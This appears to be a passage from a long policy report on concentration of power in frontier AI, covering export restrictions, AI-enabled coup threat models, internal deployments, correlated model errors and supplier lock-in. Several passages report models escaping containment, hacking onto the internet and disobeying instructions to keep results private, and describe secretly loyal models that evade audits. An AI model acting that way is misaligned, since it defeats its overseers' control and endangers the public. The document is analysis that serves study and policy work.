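Foreign institutions depend on Washington as well as the developer for access. Anthropic had just invited organisations in more than 15 countries when the government told it to cut off foreign nationals. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the order undermined the government's own programme to sell American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, makes a similar argument and expects the embargo to make other countries want their own AI more. The government replies that a foreign user might pass a dangerous capability to an enemy. That is a good reason to vet foreign hospitals and banks, but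 a ban on all foreign nationals also shuts out allies whose software Americans use.

Statements by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, show how hard it is to balance the risks of releasing the strongest models against the risks of restricting them. On 13 June he accused Anthropic of recklessness for releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Two weeks later he warned that restricting access to the best American models could make the country lose its lead.

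Unpublished criteria favour incumbents even if nobody intends it. A large developer that has read the framework can schedule its tests and launch around it. A start-up has to guess, and a month's delay hurts it more because it may have only one product. The government can reasonably keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train its model to look less capable. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models need a review, how long a review takes or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Anthropic publishes detailed entry requirements for dangerous tools without publishing its safety tests, so the government could probably publish its rules without revealing its test questions.

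### Can early users become developers?

Most early users gain nothing that would help them build a frontier model. A water company with access to Mythos can repair its software sooner, but it still has no training chips, AI researchers or copy of the model's weights. If Anthropic withdraws that access, the company can no longer use the model, though it keeps the repairs it has made.

An early user that already has chips and a model of its own could distil the restricted model. This can take about 1,000 examples, which 75 approved users could produce in a day or two. Anthropic tries to prevent this by blocking suspicious requests in Fable and keeping records of Mythos traffic. Products that return only patches and alerts also make distillation harder, because they don't reveal how the model reached its answer. But a list of flaws with tested repairs is good training material. If its contract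 allowed it, a security company with enough of these could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model, much as Cursor did with programmers' sessions.

Early users that build AI could also use the restricted model to speed up their research. Mythos Preview was closed to the public for nine weeks. If a model made a laboratory's work one and a half times as fast, nine weeks of exclusive use would add about four and a half weeks of extra progress. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all develop AI models, were launch partners. Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so they would have gained this much only if they had also used it widely in AI development.

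## Could a few trusted companies, or the government behind them, seize power?

A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house can use it when no customer, competitor or regulator can. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this exclusive control could help a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Davidson defends the argument in a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, but concedes several weak points. He ranks the danger second only to AI systems taking power for themselves.

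### Three premises

Officers seize power with troops in a military coup, whereas in an executive coup a leader who already holds office removes the limits on that office one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but he thinks these countries are much less safe from executive coups than from military ones.

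The first premise is that AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Even if the army believes them, everyone else can still make the country ungovernable. In Ghana, military rulers eventually handed back power because so many people were unhappy with their rule. They might have stayed if machines could have done the work of the officials and workers who had stopped cooperating.

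The second premise is that a developer can make an AI system loyal to one person, openly or in secret. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and Davidson expects a president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup. But he isn't confident that current law forbids programming military robots to obey only the president.

The third premise is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Otherwise, their opponents could use equally good AI to discover the plan and plot against it.

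A coup might not need all three. Davidson thinks openly loyal systems throughout the armed forces would be enough for a head of state, even without a brilliant AI strategist. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. A group with better AI would probably use it to find a way to install loyal systems. Otherwise it would have to build its own weapons in automated factories, which would require far more capable AI.

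Each of the four things that gatekeepers control affects at least one premise.

| What a company gets | Premise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | Replacing people | A model trained on an agency's records can do more of its staff's work |
| Compute | Exclusive access | The company can run more AI workers than its opponents and train stronger models |
| Permission to use secure networks | Replacing people, loyalty | The model can take over official and military work, and the contract helps decide whose orders it follows |
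| Early or internal use of a model | Exclusive access | Users have abilities that their opponents can neither match nor test |

### A company, a president or both

A company's leaders have exclusive access to a new model by default, because they decide who may use it. Making the model secretly loyal to them would be harder. No defence ministry would knowingly buy weapons that obey the supplier, so the company would have to hide the loyalty from customers, auditors and most of its own staff. Davidson points out that someone might test a stored copy of the model with a better method five years later and expose the plot.

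The company would also need control of the weapons. Davidson thinks armed forces are more likely to use hundreds of specialised AI systems than to have one general-purpose model fly every drone. The company's model would then have to plant a weakness in many of those systems without the contractors or the military noticing, which he says may be impossible. His precedents for company coups are rich American firms in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged one in a "banana republic".

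*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on tampering with models, also ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks it considers. But it warns that safeguards against insiders constrain executives least, because senior leaders can often override security controls. In an early experiment reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), outside testing mostly failed to detect loyalties that researchers had trained into models, but checks of the training data reliably found the tampering.

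A head of government doesn't need to act in secret. A president, for example, can say that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers and drones already do, and order suppliers to build it that way. The obstacles are mostly political, since Congress, the courts and the generals would have time to object. A president also lacks exclusive access unless the government takes over a developer or controls its customers. The US government cut off Anthropic's newest models within days in June 2026, but forcing unwilling engineers to train a model for a coup would be much harder.

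A company and a government acting together would be more dangerous than either alone. The company would supply the strongest models and the people who can alter them, while the government would supply weapons, legal authority and official secrecy. Each would also lose a check on its power, because the company would no longer refuse the government's orders and the government would no longer investigate the company. They would still have good reason to distrust each other, since whoever did the final training could make the models loyal only to themselves.

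### When a supplier can refuse an order

If machines replace soldiers, a supplier's refusal may be one of the last ways to stop an unlawful order. But the same power lets the supplier's managers, whom voters can't elect or remove, overrule an elected government on lawful matters. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons could be seen either way.

If a supplier announces its product's limits before the sale, the government can accept them or buy from someone else. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former Trump adviser, notes that the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's limits under both Biden and Trump. A supplier has much more power if it can change or disable a model in the middle of an operation, and if that ability were hidden, it would be close to the secret loyalty that Davidson fears.

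Giving the government complete control is also dangerous. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, opposes nationalising the developers and also licensing them, which he calls "too deep a concentration of power" and open to political pressure. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the US government to take control of AI anyway, as states did with tanks, missiles and surveillance. He worries that the strongest systems will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The same history makes a company coup seem less likely, because it suggests that a state would step in before a private owner became strong enough to challenge it.

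### Models that stay inside the company

Exclusive access is the premise with the clearest evidence in 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

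In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's study to estimate the gap between the models available to Anthropic's employees and those available to the public. Between late February and late September, the best model available to most employees scored about 5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index than the best public one. Anthropic's three successive Sonnet models improved by an average of 5 points at each step, so employees were roughly one such step ahead of the public. The estimate depends on what counts as public, and rises to 5.4 points if it allows for the weeks when Anthropic withdrew Fable.

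Some employees also have access to models with fewer restrictions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of public models. An insider could misuse one for a cyberattack, but the models can also cause harm without a malicious insider. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included an unreleased one and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Another unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them.

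OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate stages for research, employee use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company monitors all internal uses that give a model tools, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions, which gives some protection against an executive acting alone, but nobody outside the organisation has to approve them. The measures also deal mostly with models that misbehave, whereas a secretly loyal model would be doing what someone had trained it to do.

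In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The July incidents strongly support this. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A rule that applies only when a company releases a model does nothing about a model the company uses privately for a year, and may even give the company a reason to delay release.

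Brinton would go further and let developers use only publicly released models for their own research. This would end most exclusive use, but it would also pressure companies to release dangerous models so that their researchers could work with them. The law could instead require developers to tell a regulator which internal models they have, who may use them and who can switch off the monitoring. This would have much smaller drawbacks and address misuse by executives more directly.

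### What would stop a coup?

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Davidson why weapons manufacturers have never used their own fighter planes to seize power. Davidson answered that soldiers operate the weapons, and that many companies make them, so the manufacturers would have to conspire. He thinks AI could weaken both protections, because autonomous weapons need no soldiers and perhaps only one to three companies will have the strongest systems.

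Rival suppliers are an important protection against a company seizing power, and the Pentagon now has agreements with eight. Davidson accepts that a company would find this much harder if a rival's AI ran half the military. But he thinks plotters could succeed with 10 per cent of the forces if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Several suppliers therefore protect a country only if somebody is ready to use the other systems against the plotters. They do little to stop a president, who commands all the forces whichever company's software they use. Hegseth's order to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract also makes the suppliers more alike in what they let the government do.

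Courts still constrain the American government. Judge Lin quickly blocked Hegseth's order to boycott Anthropic. But judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and in Davidson's scenario the president gradually replaces those officials with loyal AI.

Employees could expose a plot at a company. Davidson thinks plotters would need the people who shape a model's behaviour in post-training, and preferably also those who test it for hidden goals. He suggests keeping the two teams' work separate, so that nobody can train a model to pass the tests. Some staff told Mills, a reporter, about their safety worries, so a secret plot would probably leak too. This protection may weaken as AI does more of the work. According to Transformer, Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code in June.

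Software also can't occupy a building, so until rulers have large numbers of autonomous weapons, they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. It took the Pentagon more than six months to move 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to other models, even though its leaders wanted the change and it only had to replace software. Building and deploying an army of robots would take far longer, and many people would notice.

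Plotters would also have to trust their AI. Filan argued that a company able to train secretly loyal systems should worry that its own AI is deceiving it too. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outsiders, including some it hadn't trained the AI to pass. But he conceded that plotters would need to spread their AI through the military faster than their competitors, so fear of losing control might hold them back. The events of 2026 make that fear more reasonable. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models are hard to contain even in tests. A cautious executive would hesitate to stage a coup with such a system, but an overconfident one might try anyway and leave the AI in charge.

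Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues in general terms that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that critics should examine each step on the way to catastrophe. A sceptic can make a strong case against the coup argument by applying this approach. A president who manages to fill the army with personally loyal machines must already have defeated the courts, Congress and the generals. The sceptic would conclude that the country lost its democracy in an ordinary political struggle, so the best defences are the ordinary ones.

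Davidson's answer is that AI shortens the time for which the president needs other people's support. Today's would-be autocrats have to keep their supporters loyal for years. A president could win approval for loyal machines once, perhaps during a crisis with China when critics are easy to dismiss, and need much less support afterwards. That seems right, and it makes decisions about whose orders military AI follows unusually hard to reverse. A takeover by a company is much less convincing for now, because it requires undetected tampering, control of many separate weapons systems and an AI that its makers can trust.

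### How long would a lead have to last?

A lead helps plotters only if they can turn it into control before their opponents catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose the amount of work a developer's AI can do after *t* months is

work = 24 / (24 − t)

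It doubles after 12 months, again after another 6, and again after another 3. A follower is on the same curve but four months behind.

| Month | Leader's AI work | Follower's AI work | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.17 times |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 times |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.40 | 1.67 times |
| 21 | 8.0 | 3.43 | 2.33 times |

With steady exponential growth, the advantage would stay at 1.17 times. The accelerating curve can't continue for long, since it becomes infinite at month 24, but it shows how a four-month lead could become very important.

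Even so, the follower reaches the leader's level four months later, so the leader would have to do something irreversible in that time. Four months might be enough for a devastating cyberattack, but the Pentagon needed longer than that to change its software suppliers. If AI research speeds up and half of the leader's extra progress leaks, the leader in the earlier example would be ten months ahead after a year. That is still little time to build an army, unless the AI can also build factories very quickly.

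A president who already commands the armed forces doesn't need such a lead. The outcome then depends on whether anyone else can replace the software in the weapons. Davidson thinks outsiders mostly couldn't, because the government controls the hardware.

### Influence without a coup

A few people could also gain most of the power even if elections continue. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country where voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Every step could be legal, so there may be no moment when a court or an army could intervene.

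Companies already have information that regulators need. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House discussed its unpublished framework for testing new models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials have good reason to ask these companies, which know much more about AI safety than the government does. But consulting them lets them shape the government's view of a danger they are creating. Outside evaluators face a similar problem, as METR did when Anthropic removed most of its strongest evidence. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI says voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting.

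AI companies and their leaders also spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. The industry is evidently too divided to lobby for a single set of rules, but candidates on both sides of the debate over AI rules now have reason to care what AI companies think of them.

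Some industry leaders want to help write the rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* also supports self-regulation, but it quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says companies adopt it partly "to stave off federal or state intervention".

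Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a similar criticism of an open letter in which AI employees asked the government to help slow development. It warns that the companies could become indispensable to "defining the dangers and writing the rules". This could happen even if the employees are sincere, because few other people understand the newest models. So far the rules are weak. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a White House commitment that Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes as voluntary and nonbinding.

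People also move between the companies and the government. In June 2025 the US Army made four current or former technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. The Army gets expertise it would struggle to hire, and the executives get to know the officers who decide what the Army needs, which could help their companies win contracts. Appointments like these are only weak evidence of influence, because nobody can tell what the Army would have decided without them.

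The best evidence that AI companies don't control the US government is how harshly it has treated some of them. In June 2026, for example, it restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A company that can lose its best product in days has a strong reason to please the president, and if it settles privately, Congress and the courts have little chance to see what it offered.

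## What happens when many institutions depend on the same few AI suppliers?

A supplier can do widespread damage without seeking power. If many institutions use the same AI system, one flaw, attack or outage can stop all of them at once. When many institutions use the same model or closely related ones, researchers call it a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one variety of crop everywhere. Institutions may also face lock-in, which means they find it hard to leave a supplier that lets them down because switching takes time, costs money or means losing data.

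### Ten agencies and one attack

Suppose a new cyberattack hits ten government agencies and has a 5 per cent chance of disabling each of them. If every agency has a different system and the systems fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* agencies fail is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where *C(10, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* agencies out of ten. Adding the results for five to ten agencies gives a chance of about 0.006 per cent that at least half fail together. If all ten share one system, either all of them fail or none does, so the chance is 5 per cent, nearly 800 times higher. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, half an agency per attack.

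The table adds two cases in between, with the agencies divided equally among the suppliers.

| Independent suppliers | At least one agency fails | At least half fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.006% | Practically zero |

If ten agencies share one AI system, most attacks harm none of them, but a successful attack can disable all ten. The case for using different systems therefore depends on whether ten failures at once are worse than ten at different times. They usually are, because agencies that still work can take over urgent jobs from one that doesn't. Splitting the agencies between two suppliers makes it much less likely that all ten fail, but it nearly doubles the chance that at least half do.

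These figures hold only if the different systems have nothing important in common. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the attack exploits a component all ten systems contain, the chance that at least half fail together rises from 0.006 per cent to about 2 per cent, even if each agency's overall risk stays at 5 per cent. Adding more suppliers that use the same component would barely reduce that chance.

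### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory of algorithmic monoculture in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can seem best to each institution separately, yet leave society worse off than less consistent but independent judgements would. For example, if every employer ranks applicants with the same program, a good applicant whom it misjudges will be rejected by all of them. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended this concern to products built on the same general-purpose model or training data, which may all reject the same people.

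Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

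How often two models agreed on errors depended more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. A customer who buys the two best models from two different companies may therefore find that they fail in much the same way.

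Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, 75 per cent would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent still got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models' errors don't explain all the exclusion. In earlier work, two members of the team argued that a monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who do well can choose the job they prefer from several offers.

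Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number where at least one is wrong. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more than two unrelated models with the same error rates would, and the maximum is 1.

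To try to predict which pairs would fail together, the researchers then ran the models' answers to other, open-ended questions through a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. Pairs whose writing shared the most patterns had an average *κ* of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for pairs that shared the fewest. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, so a buyer can't predict whether two models will fail together just by comparing what their answers say.

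Forecasting gives a more pessimistic result. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

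n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred would be worth only 1.3.

Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two people who each give a coin flip a 50 per cent chance of heads will always have the same error, even if they forecast independently. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research and may not be comparable.

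Taking a vote among models doesn't always help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer and could outvote the ones that got it right.

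Other studies find more diversity. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. One group had nearly identical patterns of deviation, but Claude and Gemini were almost independent, with a correlation of 0.12. In Spiro's study, older versions of the same two had a correlation of 0.74. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models achieved less than half the gain that full independence would have brought.

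*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of monoculture researchers find also depends on how they define independence and which models and questions they include. For instance, if they treat all questions as equally hard, models will look alike simply because they all miss the difficult ones. An agency that wants two suppliers for safety should therefore test both suppliers' models on its own work and count how often they fail on the same tasks.

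### What else do the suppliers share?

Spiro suggests that models make similar errors because developers train them on much of the same public web text, refine them with similar methods and use the same basic design. Developers that distil one another's models probably make the problem worse.

The models may also run on the same equipment. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) argues that a flaw in Nvidia's chips or the software that controls them could disable several government AI systems at once, whoever trained the models. Google's own chips give some protection, but only to customers whose supplier uses them. Agencies can buy Claude through the major cloud providers, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026), and they can also buy ChatGPT. An agency that buys both through one cloud company could lose both in a single outage.

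American suppliers also answer to the same government. A foreign hospital that used OpenAI's models as a backup for Anthropic's could have had trouble with both during the restrictions of June 2026.

### What makes a supplier hard to leave?

When an agency switches AI suppliers, its data is often the easiest thing to move, provided the contract requires export in an open format, as the GSA's new clause does. Its engineers also have to rebuild and test each connection to its email, case files and payment software. Instructions that staff wrote for one model may work badly with another, and the new system may also need security approval. Even the Pentagon, which was determined to drop Claude, couldn't do it quickly.

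Staff habits are harder to cover in a contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, said she would "weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects.

All this lets a supplier raise its price. If switching suppliers would cost an agency $3 million and the next contract lasts three years, the current supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than an equally good competitor before the agency would save money by leaving. A supplier that expects this can afford to offer the first contract for free.

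Dark (2026), in *Palantir's UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals*, accuses the US software company Palantir of doing this in Britain. Palantir provided software for housing Ukrainian refugees free of charge in 2022, and within two years the price was more than £10 million. The housing ministry later replaced it with an in-house system and says it saved millions, so lock-in isn't always permanent. Britain's electricity grid operator seems more locked in. According to a Financial Times report cited in europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit*, the operator said it couldn't hold a competition because its critical processes relied too heavily on Palantir.

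### Federal AI for a dollar

In 2025 the US government accepted several cheap introductory offers for AI tools through OneGov, a purchasing programme run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency. According to the GSA, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people.

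Tillipman warned in March 2026 that the low prices hid the cost of becoming dependent. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she says that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official, also said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

Since 1 October, US federal agencies have paid for ChatGPT by the amount of text it processes, at half OpenAI's normal price. The GSA agreement lasts 27 months and requires no minimum purchase. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also waived its usual monthly fee of $15 per user. In late October, Anthropic agreed to similar terms with a 40 per cent discount. Google's 47-cent offer was due to end on 15 November.

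If each person at an agency with 10,000 staff used $20 worth of ChatGPT a month at normal prices, the agency would now pay $1.2 million a year instead of $1. The bill is also hard to predict. In FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

The renewals only partly support Tillipman's warning. Agencies lost an almost free product, but they still got a discount, did not commit to spending anything and can choose between at least two suppliers on similar terms. The evidence of lock-in would be stronger if agencies kept paying one supplier when another offered equally good service for less, but two months is too short to see that.

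The GSA says its AI deals had saved about $1.4 billion by September. If it assumed that agencies would otherwise have bought the same licences at full price, the figure is too high, because few would have bought so many.

### The NHS platform in England

Palantir's contract to supply the Federated Data Platform to England's National Health Service (NHS) shows what happens when a customer considers leaving. The platform brings together information that hospitals keep in separate systems, such as waiting lists and operating theatre schedules. It is data software rather than a frontier AI model, but it raises the same questions about access, ownership and exit. The contract, awarded in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, is worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England committed only to the first three years, which end in March 2027, according to its *Contract explainer*.

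Palantir may process the data only on the NHS's instructions, and it can't sell the data or train AI on it. But some of its engineers can see patients' identities. NHS England had wrongly said that, in one national part of the platform, only its own staff had this access. It apologised for the error in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification* and explained that three Palantir engineers have administrator access, although they don't routinely look at patient data. In June 2026, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access. NHS England audits the logs every month. These controls are fairly strict, but the mistake gave critics good reason to distrust NHS England's assurances.

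The NHS owns the products it commissions, while Palantir owns Foundry, the underlying software. In TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir's £330 million NHS data contract*, Martin Wrigley, an MP, says the NHS will have "no software, no improvements and no intellectual property" when its subscription ends. NHS England's account contradicts him on intellectual property. But a scheduling tool made for Foundry may not work anywhere else, so the NHS could have to rebuild a tool it already owns.

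The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament that another supplier could in principle provide an equivalent to Palantir's platform, but that the NHS would need time and resources to hold a competition and move everything safely. A reader's comment on Digital Health News' *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* quotes a more confident Will Monaghan, a senior hospital technology manager, as saying the NHS could "lift and shift" onto another platform. Patient record systems are separate from Palantir's platform, so a hospital would keep its main clinical records if Palantir left.

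In June a parliamentary committee recommended against extending Palantir's NHS contract. The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* reports that ministers decided removing the company would be "too disruptive". On 16 November they extended the contract to March 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the competition for a replacement will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. The health minister, James Frith, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", but didn't say whether Palantir could bid again.

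That timetable is very tight. If the competition starts on 1 July 2027, it will finish around the end of 2028, leaving three months to move every hospital. If it starts in December, it will finish after the contract ends. Unless the 18 months include the move, the NHS will probably still need Palantir's help after March 2029. The campaign group Foxglove says the contract already obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If so, the NHS could also have started to leave in 2027.

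Supporters say the platform is already helping patients. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that 139 hospital trusts, which run NHS hospitals, were live on it by the end of May. Trusts with its theatre-scheduling tool had treated 111,589 more surgical patients than before. At trusts with its discharge tool, OPTICA, patients who stayed more than a week spent on average 13.6 per cent fewer days than before waiting to leave after doctors had declared them fit.

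These figures compare performance before and after a trust adopted the tools, so other changes could explain the improvement. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) records that NHS England agreed to make this clearer. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, compared trusts that had OPTICA with trusts that didn't, and its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, reported no meaningful difference in discharge delays. Trusts that adopted the tool had already been improving and continued at about the same rate. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't measure the effect of the theatre tool.

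The Week also relays a report that 52 of the 139 live trusts used none of the platform's apps, so those trusts could presumably leave without much trouble. According to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS's fragmented governance problem?*, a government authority now puts the programme's lifetime cost at £1.1 billion and its benefits at £808 million. The final report of Imperial College London's independent evaluation isn't due until 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of the next supplier. So when ministers judged the platform too disruptive to remove, no one had yet established how much good it does.

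### When is one good supplier worth the risk?

A customer that divides its work among too many suppliers gives up the advantages of large ones. Large suppliers can afford specialist security teams, and those that run their software in the cloud can fix a flaw once for every customer. If ten agencies ran their own copies, each would have to install the fix, and delays are dangerous now that models like Mythos can exploit published flaws so quickly. But a faulty update to a shared service can also reach every customer at once.

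Central purchasing saves money too. The GSA estimates that agencies can save 70 to 90 per cent on tools they already use, according to FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. Heather Stier, a GSA adviser, argues that fragmented buying also makes risks harder to manage. OpenAI offers its defensive cybersecurity tools at half price to every verified government body. That discount may help a small town more than a full-price contract with a supplier nobody else uses.

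A shared system can be the better choice if it is much safer. Suppose it reduces the chance of failure in an attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and each isolated failure costs an agency $10 million. With ten independent systems, failures would cost an average of $5 million per attack. The shared system would cost less as long as a simultaneous failure at all ten agencies cost under $500 million, five times the cost of ten separate failures. Ten offices that use AI to summarise documents could probably stay well below that limit by working more slowly for a week. Ten neighbouring hospitals might not, because they would have nowhere to send emergency patients if they all lost their systems on the same night.

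## Would fewer frontier developers be safer than many?

Some researchers think frontier AI would be safer if fewer companies built it, an argument similar to the case for relying on one very safe supplier. High training costs already keep the number of developers small, so in the United States the choice is roughly between today's five leading developers and one or two.

### The case for fewer

A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut its safety tests short. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, while a sole developer would lose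 only some revenue by waiting that long.

Fewer developers would also mean fewer places to steal a model from. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance each year of copying the weights from any one company. With five companies and independent attempts, the chance that at least one has its weights stolen is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A single developer would attract all the spies who now divide their efforts, but theft would still be less likely as long as that developer's yearly risk stayed below 41 per cent.

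Fewer frontier developers would be easier to inspect. At the pace of METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, one team could inspect four companies a year, and each company would have released several new models before the team returned.

A sole developer would also bear more of the damage from its own accidents. Suppose an accident at any company would cost the AI industry $100 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. Suppose also that one company could cut its chance of an accident by 5 percentage points with a safety delay costing it $2 billion. The delay would save the industry an expected $5 billion, so a sole developer would accept it. One of five equal companies would save only $1 billion, so it would skip the delay. Neither would count the harm to bystanders unless the law made it pay for that too.

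### A model of the race

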